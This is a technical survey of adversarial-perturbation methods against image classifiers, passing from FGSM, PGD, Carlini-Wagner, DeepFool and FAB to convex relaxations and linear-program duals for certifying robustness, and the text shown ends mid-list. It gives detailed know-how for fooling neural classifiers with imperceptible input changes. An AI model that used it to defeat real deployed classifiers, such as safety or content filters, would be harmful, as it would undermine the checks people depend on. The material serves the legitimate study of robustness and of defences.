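# Convex relaxation and ADMM methods for generating adversarial perturbations

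## The optimisation problem behind an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify an object it had recognised. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the phenomenon for deep networks and used an optimiser to find the perturbations. Random noise would be unlikely to produce them. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed perturbations roughly sixteen times weaker caused the network to misclassify every image.

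Much of the later work concerns how to search for the smallest harmful change. This is hard, so researchers replace it with problems that a solver can handle. Some split the problem into easier steps with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which copies a variable, solves for each copy in turn and pushes the copies to agree.

### The problem and its vocabulary

Let x0 be the original input, a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 (one per pixel for a grey image), and let δ be the perturbation. The problem is then:

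minimise the size of δ

subject to: the classifier gives x0 + δ a different label from x0,

and every entry of x0 + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The last line is the box constraint, which keeps the result a valid image.

A network with several classes computes a score for each class, the logits Z(x), and converts them into probabilities. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin m(x) is the logit of the original label minus the highest logit of any other label. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0, a cat picture has a margin of 0.8. A perturbation that changes the first two to 4.6 and 4.7 lowers the margin to −0.1, and the label becomes "dog". *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) computes the same difference from probabilities. The two versions have the same sign because the conversion preserves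 the order of the classes, but their slopes, which solvers follow, differ a great deal.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin is negative, regardless of the new label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result. They report targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target, so two published figures for the size of a targeted attack may measure different things.

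Size itself has four common measures, which rank perturbations differently:

| Size | What it measures | Four pixels changed by 0.1 | One pixel changed by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 4 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.4 |

None of these distance measures matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. For ℓ0, they count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels change, while an earlier attack counted each changed channel separately.

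The attacker's access to the network matters as much as the quantity being minimised. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and can calculate gradients, which show how each logit responds to each pixel. The work is counted in gradient evaluations, each of which takes one backward pass through the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, and the work is counted in queries. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues that the white-box assumption is realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack that, and transfer the result. Transfer can work, but the smallest perturbation for one network is a poor candidate for attacking another. In the 2013 experiments, minimal perturbations computed for one small digit classifier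 fooled a second classifier with the same training images 26.2% of the time, and one with entirely separate training images 5.9% of the time. When enlarged by a bit more than half, they succeeded 98% and 43% of the time, while random noise of that larger size caused under 3% errors.

### Where convexity fails

A convex objective is shaped like a smooth bowl, so following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point from any start. Constraints restrict the search to the feasible set, which contains the points that satisfy them. This set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the objective or the feasible set is not convex, the search can stop at a point that is lower than its neighbours, and nothing about that point shows whether a lower one exists elsewhere.

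The box constraint and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are convex, but the misclassification constraint is not. If adding a pattern to an image x0 fools the classifier and subtracting the same pattern fools it too, the midpoint of the two altered images is x0, which the classifier gets right. The set of adversarial inputs is therefore not convex. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show that this happens even when every logit is a linear function of the input. The inputs that keep the original label then form a convex polyhedron, and the adversarial inputs are everything outside it. The linear problem is still easy to solve, because the polyhedron has at most one flat face per rival label and a formula gives the distance to each. The smallest perturbation is the one that reaches the nearest face. In a deep network the faces are curved, so the formula no longer applies. Targeted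 attacks on linear classifiers have a convex constraint, since the region belonging to a single label is convex, but in a deep network that region too can take almost any shape.

The ℓ0 count fails for a different reason. If one perturbation changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, each has an ℓ0 size of 1, but their average changes both pixels and has a size of 2. A convex function could not exceed 1 there. The count also has no useful slope, because shrinking a pixel's change from 0.4 to 0.001 leaves the count at 1. Carlini and Wagner work around this by running an ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least. The remaining set is minimal in that the procedure cannot shrink it further, but a smaller set may exist.

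The remaining difficulty comes from binary variables, which an attacker may use to choose explicitly which entries to change. Each entry has a variable that equals 1 if the entry is changed and 0 if it is left alone. Fractional values are not allowed, so the feasible set consists of isolated points. A digit image of 784 pixels has 2^784 possible selections, about 10^236.

### Relaxation, approximation and reformulation

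Three remedies have similar names in this literature but give different guarantees. One of them, relaxation, enlarges the feasible set. For example, letting each yes-or-no variable take any value between 0 and 1 keeps every original choice and adds new ones. The minimum over the larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum. If a convex relaxation has an optimum of 0.3 and somebody finds a working perturbation of size 0.5, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Convexity matters because the bound holds only if the solver reaches the relaxed optimum. The relaxed solution may be useless as an attack, since it may require half-changing a pixel.

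An approximation replaces the problem with a similar one that need not contain the original's solutions. The main example is linearisation, in which the attacker replaces the network near x0 with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function with the same value and slope at x0. The resulting problem can be convex and very quick to solve, but its solution may fail on the real network, which may also have a smaller adversarial perturbation that the linearised version misses. The solution therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Balda and colleagues call their linearised constraint a "relaxation", which invites confusion between relaxation and approximation.

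An exact reformulation rewrites the problem without changing its solutions. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition "the label is t" with an equivalent inequality f(x) ≤ 0, where f can be, for instance, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. They also remove the box constraint by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. These steps allow the use of solvers that need smooth functions or cannot handle constraints, but they do not make the problem convex.

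Attackers very commonly replace the constraint that the input receive the wrong label with a penalty in the objective. They minimise size + c·f(x0 + δ), where c sets the weight of misclassification against size. Papers differ on whether this is equivalent to the constrained problem. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* used the penalised form and describes it as exact for convex losses but only an approximation for networks. Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent, in the sense that some c makes their optima coincide. The choice of loss explains part of the disagreement. If f drops to zero when the target label wins and stays there, a large enough c can make the optima coincide even without convexity, provided f rises steeply enough on the other side of the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling after the target label wins, so a solver can keep increasing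 the perturbation's size to gain confidence.

In either case the equivalence concerns true optima, which gradient descent on a network may not reach. Carlini and Wagner's measurements show the gap. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that produced a success gave a result within 5% of the best they found at any c, and in 98% of cases the result was within 30%.

Every candidate must therefore be run through the real network, which takes one forward pass, before it is counted as a success. A linearised solution may stop short of the real boundary, and a relaxed solution may need rounding that undoes the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, warn that none of the methods they use guarantees a wrong label. Saving the image can also undo an attack, because stored images allow only 256 levels per pixel, while solvers treat brightness as continuous,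 which is itself a relaxation. Carlini and Wagner round the result, repair it one pixel at a time if rounding has weakened it, and report success rates only for the rounded images. Without such a check, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs that end up with the wrong label the attacker aimed for, means little.

### The attacks that later methods start from

Several baseline attacks instead fix a budget ε for the size of δ and look for the perturbation within it that most increases the classifier's loss. The smallest budget at which an ideal solver succeeds is the answer to the original problem, but a single run shows only whether the attack succeeds at one budget.

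The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solves a linearised version of this problem with an ℓ∞ budget. Each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

x0 + ε·sign(∇J(x0)),

where J is the training loss. This takes one gradient evaluation. Many tiny changes add up: with n pixels and an average absolute gradient g, the linearised loss rises by ε·g·n. At ε = 0.25 the method caused 89.4% errors on handwritten digits in a network without special defences. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success on deep networks as evidence that those networks are also too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, having found significantly more non-linearity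 along the FGSM direction than along random directions. FGSM can work without that explanation, but a linear forecast of its effect is then least reliable where the attack goes.

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single FGSM step with a series of small signed steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to within ε of the original image. With ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, their rule gives 20 steps, which require 20 gradient evaluations instead of one. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the iterated method produced better adversarial images than FGSM for ε below 48, but it did not improve further at larger ε.

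In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the same iteration started from random points inside the allowed set. After each step, PGD projects the result onto that set, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping. To study the shape of the loss surface, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many distinct maxima, with lower loss on the line between them, so the problem is non-convex. But the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and from this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, and their evidence came from digits and small colour images.

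Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest-perturbation problem. Their ℓ2 attack minimises the squared ℓ2 size of δ plus c times the hinge loss

max(max Z_i − Z_t, −κ),

where the inner maximum runs over all labels i other than the target t. The loss falls as the target gains on its strongest rival and goes flat once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 a bare win is enough; a larger κ buys a more confident error, which transfers better to other networks. The untargeted counterpart is max(m(x), −κ).

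They chose this loss after testing seven candidates. The worst, cross-entropy, produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Its slope was around 2^−20 near the original image and around 2^−1 near the adversarial one, so no single c could balance loss against size along the whole path. Logits change far more evenly. The tests used 20 trial values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 gradient evaluations for one image. The new attacks also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. That defence had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but it had looked strong because the earlier solvers were weak.

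The elastic-net attack (EAD), from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, keeps the hinge loss and adds an ℓ1 term:

minimise c·f(x0 + δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to the box constraint.

With β = 0 this is Carlini and Wagner's problem. The ℓ1 term is a convex approximation to the ℓ0 count and favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. It has a kink at zero, which the tanh substitution handles poorly, and changing β hardly affected the results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the smooth terms and the ℓ1 term separately. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the smooth part and then applies a shrinkage formula to each pixel. With β = 0.01, a pixel that has moved by 0.004 returns to its original value, and one that has moved by 0.05 keeps a change of 0.04, clipped to the box if necessary. This shrinkage is a proximal step, which exactly minimises the sum of a function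 and a squared distance to a given point. Zhao and colleagues also kept the hinge loss, and their ADMM attack similarly separates the network from the measure of perturbation size.

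## Replacing the classifier with a linear approximation

The misclassification constraint is the main obstacle to convexity, so Balda and colleagues replace the margin with its linear approximation at x0. The resulting problem is convex and has a closed-form solution for each measure of perturbation size. FGSM and a single step of DeepFool are special cases.

### From two classifiers to one convex problem

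Balda and colleagues begin with two classifiers. One is the network and the other, which they call the oracle, stands for a human observer and has scores and a margin of its own. An adversarial perturbation has to make the network's margin negative while the observer's stays positive. Nobody can write down the observer's scores, so they substitute a bound ε on the size of δ, on the assumption that people overlook changes that small. They also replace the network's margin with a linear function. The task is then to find a δ with

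m(x0) + ∇m·δ < 0 and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Here ∇m is the gradient of the margin at x0, with one slope per entry, and ∇m·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in its entry. The subscript p is 1, 2 or ∞, depending on the norm used to measure the size of δ. The points that satisfy the linear condition form a half-space and those within the bound form a ball (a cube for ℓ∞), both of which are convex, so their overlap is also convex.

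There may be no overlap. Hölder's inequality limits how far a bounded change can move a linear function: ∇m·δ is never below −‖∇m‖_q·‖δ‖_p, where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. A bound on the ℓ∞ size of δ thus goes with the ℓ1 size of the gradient, a bound on ℓ1 goes with ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Every δ within the budget therefore gives

m(x0) + ∇m·δ ≥ m(x0) − ε‖∇m‖_q.

If ε‖∇m‖_q < m(x0), the right-hand side is positive and the problem has no solution. A perturbation must have size at least m(x0)/‖∇m‖_q to reach the linearised boundary.

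Balda and colleagues get round the infeasible cases by keeping one requirement and optimising the other. The fixed-budget version keeps ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and makes the linearised margin as low as possible. The best δ turns Hölder's inequality into an equality:

δ = −ε · sign(∇m)·|∇m|^(q−1) / ‖∇m‖_q^(q−1),

where the sign and the power apply to each entry separately. For ℓ∞, q equals 1, the powers all become 1, and the formula shrinks to a signed gradient step, δ = −ε·sign(∇m). Putting the negative training loss −J in place of m gives ε·sign(∇J), which is FGSM.

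The minimum-size version keeps the linearised condition and minimises ‖δ‖_p. Its solution points the same way, with ε set to the smallest budget that works:

δ = −m(x0) · sign(∇m)·|∇m|^(q−1) / ‖∇m‖_q^q.

This is one step of DeepFool. In their longer follow-up, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) give the exponent in this denominator as q−1. That must be a slip, since the resulting step generally misses the linearised boundary, and the DeepFool paper has q.

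### A worked example

Take an input with two entries, a margin of 0.6 and the gradient (3, 1), so that lowering the first entry reduces the margin three times as fast as lowering the second. The smallest changes that bring the linearised margin to zero are:

| Size minimised | Dual size of the gradient | Smallest size | Change δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.6/4 = 0.15 | (−0.15, −0.15) |
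| ℓ2 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0.6/3.16 ≈ 0.19 | (−0.18, −0.06) |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 0.6/3 = 0.2 | (−0.2, 0) |

Each change lowers the linearised margin by exactly 0.6, to zero, and a slightly larger change makes it negative. Under ℓ∞, moving the second entry as far as the first doesn't increase the norm, so both move by the full amount. Under ℓ2, the changes are proportional to the slopes. Under ℓ1, the whole change goes to the entry with the steepest slope, because a unit of change there lowers the margin most. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would be infeasible because it lowers the margin by at most 0.4, leaving 0.2.

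These formulas ignore the box constraint. Suppose x0 = (0.1, 0.5), so the first entry can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero. That fall lowers the margin by 0.3. The second entry has a slope of 1, so it must fall by 0.3 to remove the remaining 0.3. The smallest change is then (−0.1, −0.3) under all three measures, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.3, twice what the formula gave. Clipping the unconstrained answers to the box does not produce this change. The ℓ2 answer, for example, becomes (−0.1, −0.06), which leaves a linearised margin of 0.24.

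The problem stays convex when an attacker adds the box constraint or any other convex constraint, but the one-line formula no longer solves it. The box can also leave the problem with no solution. From x0 = (0.1, 0.2), setting both entries to zero lowers the margin by only 0.5, so no budget is large enough.

### What the ratio says about the network

Balda and colleagues take the infeasibility condition to mean that an adversarial perturbation of a classifier should have size at least m(x0)/‖∇m‖_q. This bound holds only for the linear model, not for the network itself. In the example, suppose both entries fall by the same amount t and the network's actual margin along this path is 0.6 − 4t − 5t². Its value and slope at t = 0 match those of the linear model, which predicts a crossing at t = 0.15. But the margin reaches zero at about t = 0.129, so a perturbation smaller than the supposed minimum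 works. If the margin is instead 0.6 − 4t + 5t², it reaches zero at t = 0.2, and the perturbation of size 0.15 fails.

A guaranteed lower bound on the size of a perturbation that changes the label requires a bound on the gradient throughout a region around x0, not only at x0. If ‖∇m‖_q stays below G everywhere within distance r of x0, then no perturbation smaller than both r and m(x0)/G can change the label.

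The ratio is an estimate that takes little computation, and Balda and colleagues propose averaging it over a test set to measure robustness. Experiments are needed to determine how well it tracks the perturbations that attacks find.

### DeepFool: linearise, step, repeat

A step to the boundary of the linear model may land well short of the network's own boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues respond by linearising again at the new point. For a network with several classes, DeepFool works as follows:

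1. At the current point, initially x0, compute every logit and its gradient.
2. For each rival label, take the gap between its logit and the original label's, and divide it by the dual size of the difference between their gradients. This is the linearised distance to the boundary with that rival.
3. Choose the nearest rival and step onto its linearised boundary with the minimum-size formula.
4. Run the network on the result. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise return to step 1.

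The nearest competing class can change between iterations of DeepFool. Because the steps can converge to the decision boundary without crossing it, DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2%.

For the curved margin 0.6 − 4t + 5t², the first step goes to t = 0.15, where the margin is still 0.11 and the slope has weakened from −4 to −2.5. The second step goes to 0.195 and the third to 0.1999, just short of the crossing at 0.2. The extra 2% moves the input to 0.204, and the label changes. With two classes, this procedure is Newton's method for finding a root, applied to one equation in many unknowns.

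When the curvature has the opposite sign, iteration does not help. With the margin 0.6 − 4t − 5t², the first step goes to t = 0.15, past the boundary at 0.129. DeepFool stops there, with a perturbation 16% larger than necessary, and then enlarges it by another 2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and do not claim that it finds the minimum perturbation.

In the DeepFool paper's experiments, the method usually needed fewer than three iterations. On Network in Network, a convolutional classifier for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 1.1 seconds to compute on a 2015 laptop. The penalised optimiser from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. FGSM took only 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%.

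The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM was designed for ℓ∞, and here it used the same ε for every image, set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so the easy images were perturbed far more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in ℓ∞, FGSM's perturbations on this network were three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times. The comparison with the older optimiser is fairer, and there DeepFool's advantage is mostly speed.

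Training on oversized perturbations can also harm a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained each network for five more passes over perturbed images. Network in Network's error on clean photographs fell from 11.5% to 11.2% with DeepFool's images but rose to 21.2% with FGSM's. Robustness, measured with DeepFool, increased by about 40% with DeepFool's images but fell on some networks with FGSM's. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the benefit. The researchers argue that a large enough change actually turns a 1 into a 7, so the network learns from wrong labels.

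### One step against many

Balda and colleagues tested their fixed-budget attack on four networks, always with an ℓ∞ budget. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they used Network in Network and a 40-layer DenseNet. They measured the fooling ratio, the percentage of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the perturbation.

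Their one-step attack changes every entry of the input by ε, opposite in sign to the margin's gradient. An iterative version takes n steps of size ε/n and recomputes the gradient before each, so no entry changes by more than ε in total. Another variant lowers only the original label's score, which takes less computation when there are many classes but does not show whether another label now scores higher. They compared these attacks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and random changes of ±ε.

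Among the one-step methods, the margin attack beat FGSM, and the variant that needs less computation roughly matched FGSM. Iterative attacks did better than one-step attacks, though only slightly on one network from each dataset. The iterative margin attack beat DeepFool, and Balda and colleagues report in the follow-up that it also beat PGD.

Part of the attack's lead over DeepFool comes from the scoring. A fixed-budget attack uses the full budget ε on every image. DeepFool stops at the first wrong label, and an image is scored as a failure if its perturbation exceeds ε, even if another perturbation within ε would have fooled the classifier. The lead over PGD is more informative because both attacks use the same budget and differ mainly in that this one uses the margin where PGD uses the training loss. Even so, Balda and colleagues suggest that PGD may remain the better choice for adversarial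 training.

They also compared three measures of robustness:

| Network | Test error | Average DeepFool perturbation, relative to the image | Average m/‖∇m‖₁ | Smallest ε at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
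| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.010 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. DenseNet misclassifies far fewer clean images than Network in Network, but smaller perturbations fool it, so accuracy on clean images does not predict robustness here.

All three measures rank the networks in the same order, which Balda and colleagues take as a sign that their ratio is sound. This is weak evidence, because digits and photographs differ so much that the only close comparisons are between one pair of networks per dataset. The sizes are more informative. The ratio is within about 6% of DeepFool's figure on the fully connected digit network, but only a third of DeepFool's figure on the photographs. DeepFool's column divides by the image's largest pixel value, but that value is usually close to 1 and can hardly explain a factor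 of three. Either the linear approximation greatly underestimated the perturbation needed on these networks or DeepFool's perturbations were much larger than necessary, and the table doesn't show which.

### Projecting onto the boundary and the box together

DeepFool measures each step from its current point, so nothing draws the search back towards x0. It also projects onto the linearised boundary before clipping to the valid range, which left a margin of 0.24 in the two-entry example. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a similar treatment of the valid range in SparseFool, a related method that takes ℓ1 steps and moves out-of-range values back into range.

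The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, from Croce and Hein's (2019) *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrects both faults. It looks for the nearest point that is both on the linearised boundary and inside the box. From x0 = (0.1, 0.5), it finds the change (−0.1, −0.3) directly. The exact projection takes about as long as sorting the list of entries, which is far less than a pass through a deep network. If the linearised boundary doesn't intersect the box, as happens from (0.1, 0.2), FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the boundary.

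Each iteration linearises at the current point, picks the nearest rival as DeepFool does, and then projects both the current point and x0 onto that boundary within the box. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on x0's projection is

α = d / (d + d0),

where d and d0 are the distances of the current point and of x0 to the linearised boundary. Croce and Hein cap α at 0.1 for digits and CIFAR-10 images. The closer the search gets to the boundary, the smaller α becomes, because the linearisation is most accurate near the current point and x0 may lie outside the region where it holds. FAB also overshoots each projection slightly, by 5% on these datasets, to get across the boundary sooner.

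FAB doesn't stop when it finds a wrong label, as DeepFool would. It records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards x0, and continues from there, so it follows the decision boundary towards closer points. At the end, it searches the straight line between its best point and x0 for the place where the line crosses the boundary, which takes three forward passes. It can also restart from random points around x0. Croce and Hein added these parts to DeepFool in stages on an adversarially trained digit network and found that each one strengthened the attack.

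They scored attacks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack within a given perturbation budget, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five budgets, robust accuracy under ℓ2 was 56.1% for DeepFool, 44.9% for PGD with 100 restarts, and 35.6% for FAB with 100 restarts. Under ℓ∞, FAB was barely ahead of PGD, at 45.5% against 46.1%. On larger photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better under both norms.

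FAB's speed advantage is easier to establish, because a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. With 100 restarts each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets under ℓ∞ or ℓ2. With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds and its results were only slightly worse. Its running time grows with the number of classes, since each iteration needs the gradient of every logit. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein recommend a version that considers only one likely alternative class, chosen in advance.

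### Where the linear forecast fails

A linear approximation needs a usable gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is already small near the original image, and it can round to zero when the correct logit is much larger than the others. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defence, a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy. Dividing all the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% on the unmodified network. It divides logit differences by their gradients, so multiplying every logit by the same number has no effect.

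The choice between logits and probabilities matters for the same reason. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the difference in probabilities is 0.96, but its slope at that point is only 0.035 per unit of logit gap. A linear approximation of this difference therefore puts the boundary 27 units away, nearly seven times too far. With a gap of 10, it is about 1,100 times too far. This error affects the minimum-size formula and the ratio m/‖∇m‖, but not the fixed-budget formula, which uses only the gradient's direction. Balda and colleagues use probabilities, but their average ratios are so small that they probably computed them from logits or avoided saturation in some other way.

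An attack that is insensitive to scale can still be misled by gradients. If the gradient at a point has the wrong direction, FAB projects onto the wrong boundary, just as DeepFool does. Croce and Hein say that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking, where gradients don't lead an attack to perturbations that exist. In their own ℓ∞ tests, however, FAB's worst result was 17.1 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model and budget, while PGD's worst was 10.7 points behind.

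Curvature is a separate source of error. The neglected second-order term can be as large as ½·C·d times the linear one, where d is the ℓ2 length of the step and C is the largest curvature at the point divided by the length of the gradient. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports an average C of 74 for a standard CIFAR-10 network. It takes a step of about 0.1 to fool such a network, and at that length the second-order term could be nearly four times the linear one. This is the worst case over all directions. Most directions are much flatter, which is why linearisation works as often as it does, and *SuperDeepFool* cites earlier findings that decision boundaries curve little on average near real images.

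They also prove that DeepFool reaches the boundary of a two-class network under certain conditions. The gradient must have length at least ζ and change no faster than a rate β within a ball around x0 that contains a boundary point, and the ball's radius must be below (ζ/β)². Flat regions violate the condition on ζ, and sharp bends make β large. The theorem also excludes the many networks with kinks where the gradient jumps. Even where it applies, it doesn't guarantee that the boundary point DeepFool reaches is the nearest one.

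Two measurements show how far DeepFool's perturbations are from minimal. The first is how much they can be shrunk, since shrinking a minimal perturbation at all should restore the correct label. On ResNet-18, a common residual network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues could shrink them by about 10% before most stopped working. The second is their direction. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient there should be 1. The cosine averaged 0.89 on LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, where the perturbations were almost parallel to the boundary.

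Recomputing the gradient corrects the undershoot but not this error in direction, because DeepFool's successive steps follow a bent path. To straighten the path, SuperDeepFool takes the gradient at the point where DeepFool crossed the boundary, keeps only the part of δ that lies along that gradient, and restarts DeepFool from the resulting point if the label is correct again. The cosine on ResNet-18 rose to 0.72. On ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the median ℓ2 perturbation fell from 0.31 with DeepFool to 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, while the number of gradient evaluations rose from 23 to 37. FAB reached 0.10 with 900 evaluations, and the Carlini and Wagner attack reached 0.21 with more than 82,000.

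Running more iterations does not reliably produce smaller perturbations. On a digit-classification network trained for robustness, DeepFool's median perturbation was 5.31. FAB reduced the median to 3.34 with 10,000 gradient evaluations, while SuperDeepFool reduced it to 1.37 with 52. ALMA, which uses Lagrange multipliers instead of projections, reached 1.26 with 1,000. Each figure is an upper bound on the true minimum.

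## Relaxing the network itself with linear and semidefinite programs

Unlike linearisation, a relaxation of the network can prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the label. Such a proof is called a certificate of robustness. The usual method keeps the weights of every layer and relaxes only the non-linear units, so the relaxed network can produce every output of the real network and some that the real one cannot. If no perturbation within the budget makes the relaxed network mislabel the input, then none can make the real network mislabel it.

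### From one unit to a triangle

Most of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum x from the previous layer and outputs y = max(0, x), whose graph is a bent line and so not a convex set. Suppose that perturbations within the budget can move x anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the smallest convex region that contains it:

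y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 1 should produce an output of 1, but the triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows up to 0.75. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is linear over the whole range and the relaxation is exact, so only unstable units, which can switch on or off within the budget, introduce errors.

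These errors combine. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use a small example with two perturbed entries, δ1 and δ2, and two units:

y1 = max(0, δ1 + δ2), y2 = max(0, δ1 − δ2).

If each entry of δ ranges from −1 to 1, y1 + y2 never exceeds 2 in the real network. Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow y1 up to (δ1 + δ2)/2 + 1 and y2 up to (δ1 − δ2)/2 + 1. These bounds sum to δ1 + 2, which reaches 3 when δ1 = 1. At δ = (1, 0), for example, both units output 1 in the real network, but the triangles allow 1.5 each.

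The relaxation error carries into the second layer, which adds its own. A unit that computes max(0, y1 + y2 − 2) always outputs 0 in the real network, but in the relaxed one its input and output can both reach 1. Cruder bounds increase the error. Interval arithmetic, for example, bounds each unit separately. Since y1 and y2 can each reach 2, it sets u = 2 for the new unit, which widens the triangle and lets the output reach 1.5. The values of l and u in deep layers therefore matter a great deal, and verifiers often compute them by solving the relaxed problem for each unit in turn, starting from the first layer.

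Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, picture the accumulation another way. They treat a simplified relaxation, which bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as a linear network whose attacker can perturb both the image and the input to every unstable ReLU. The effects of these perturbations add up at the output.

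### The linear program and its dual

The triangles, the weights and an ℓ∞ budget all give linear constraints, and the margin over a rival label is a linear function of the last layer. Finding the lowest relaxed margin is therefore a linear program. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) sets up one such program for each rival. If every minimum is positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the label. A negative minimum is inconclusive. Suppose the margin in the two-unit example is 2.5 − y1 − y2. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the input is robust, but the linear program returns −0.5 and fails to certify it.

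Standard solvers are too slow for this. The program has a variable for every unit, and computing l and u requires solving more programs for each unit. Zhu and colleagues cite measurements in which solving the triangle programs took 34 to 1,523 times as long as solving the simplified relaxation, which has a closed-form solution.

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual that maximises something else, and any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A reasonable guess at the dual solution is therefore already a valid certificate. They show that such a guess takes one backward pass, much like the pass that computes a gradient:

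1. Start with the slopes of the margin and pass them backwards through the weights.
2. At a unit that is always on, pass the slope unchanged. At one that is always off, pass zero.
3. At an unstable unit, multiply the slope by u/(u − l).
4. Take the margin that the resulting linear network gives at x0. Subtract ε times the ℓ1 size of the slopes that reached the input. Then, for every unstable unit whose output lowers the margin, subtract |l| times the size of its scaled slope.

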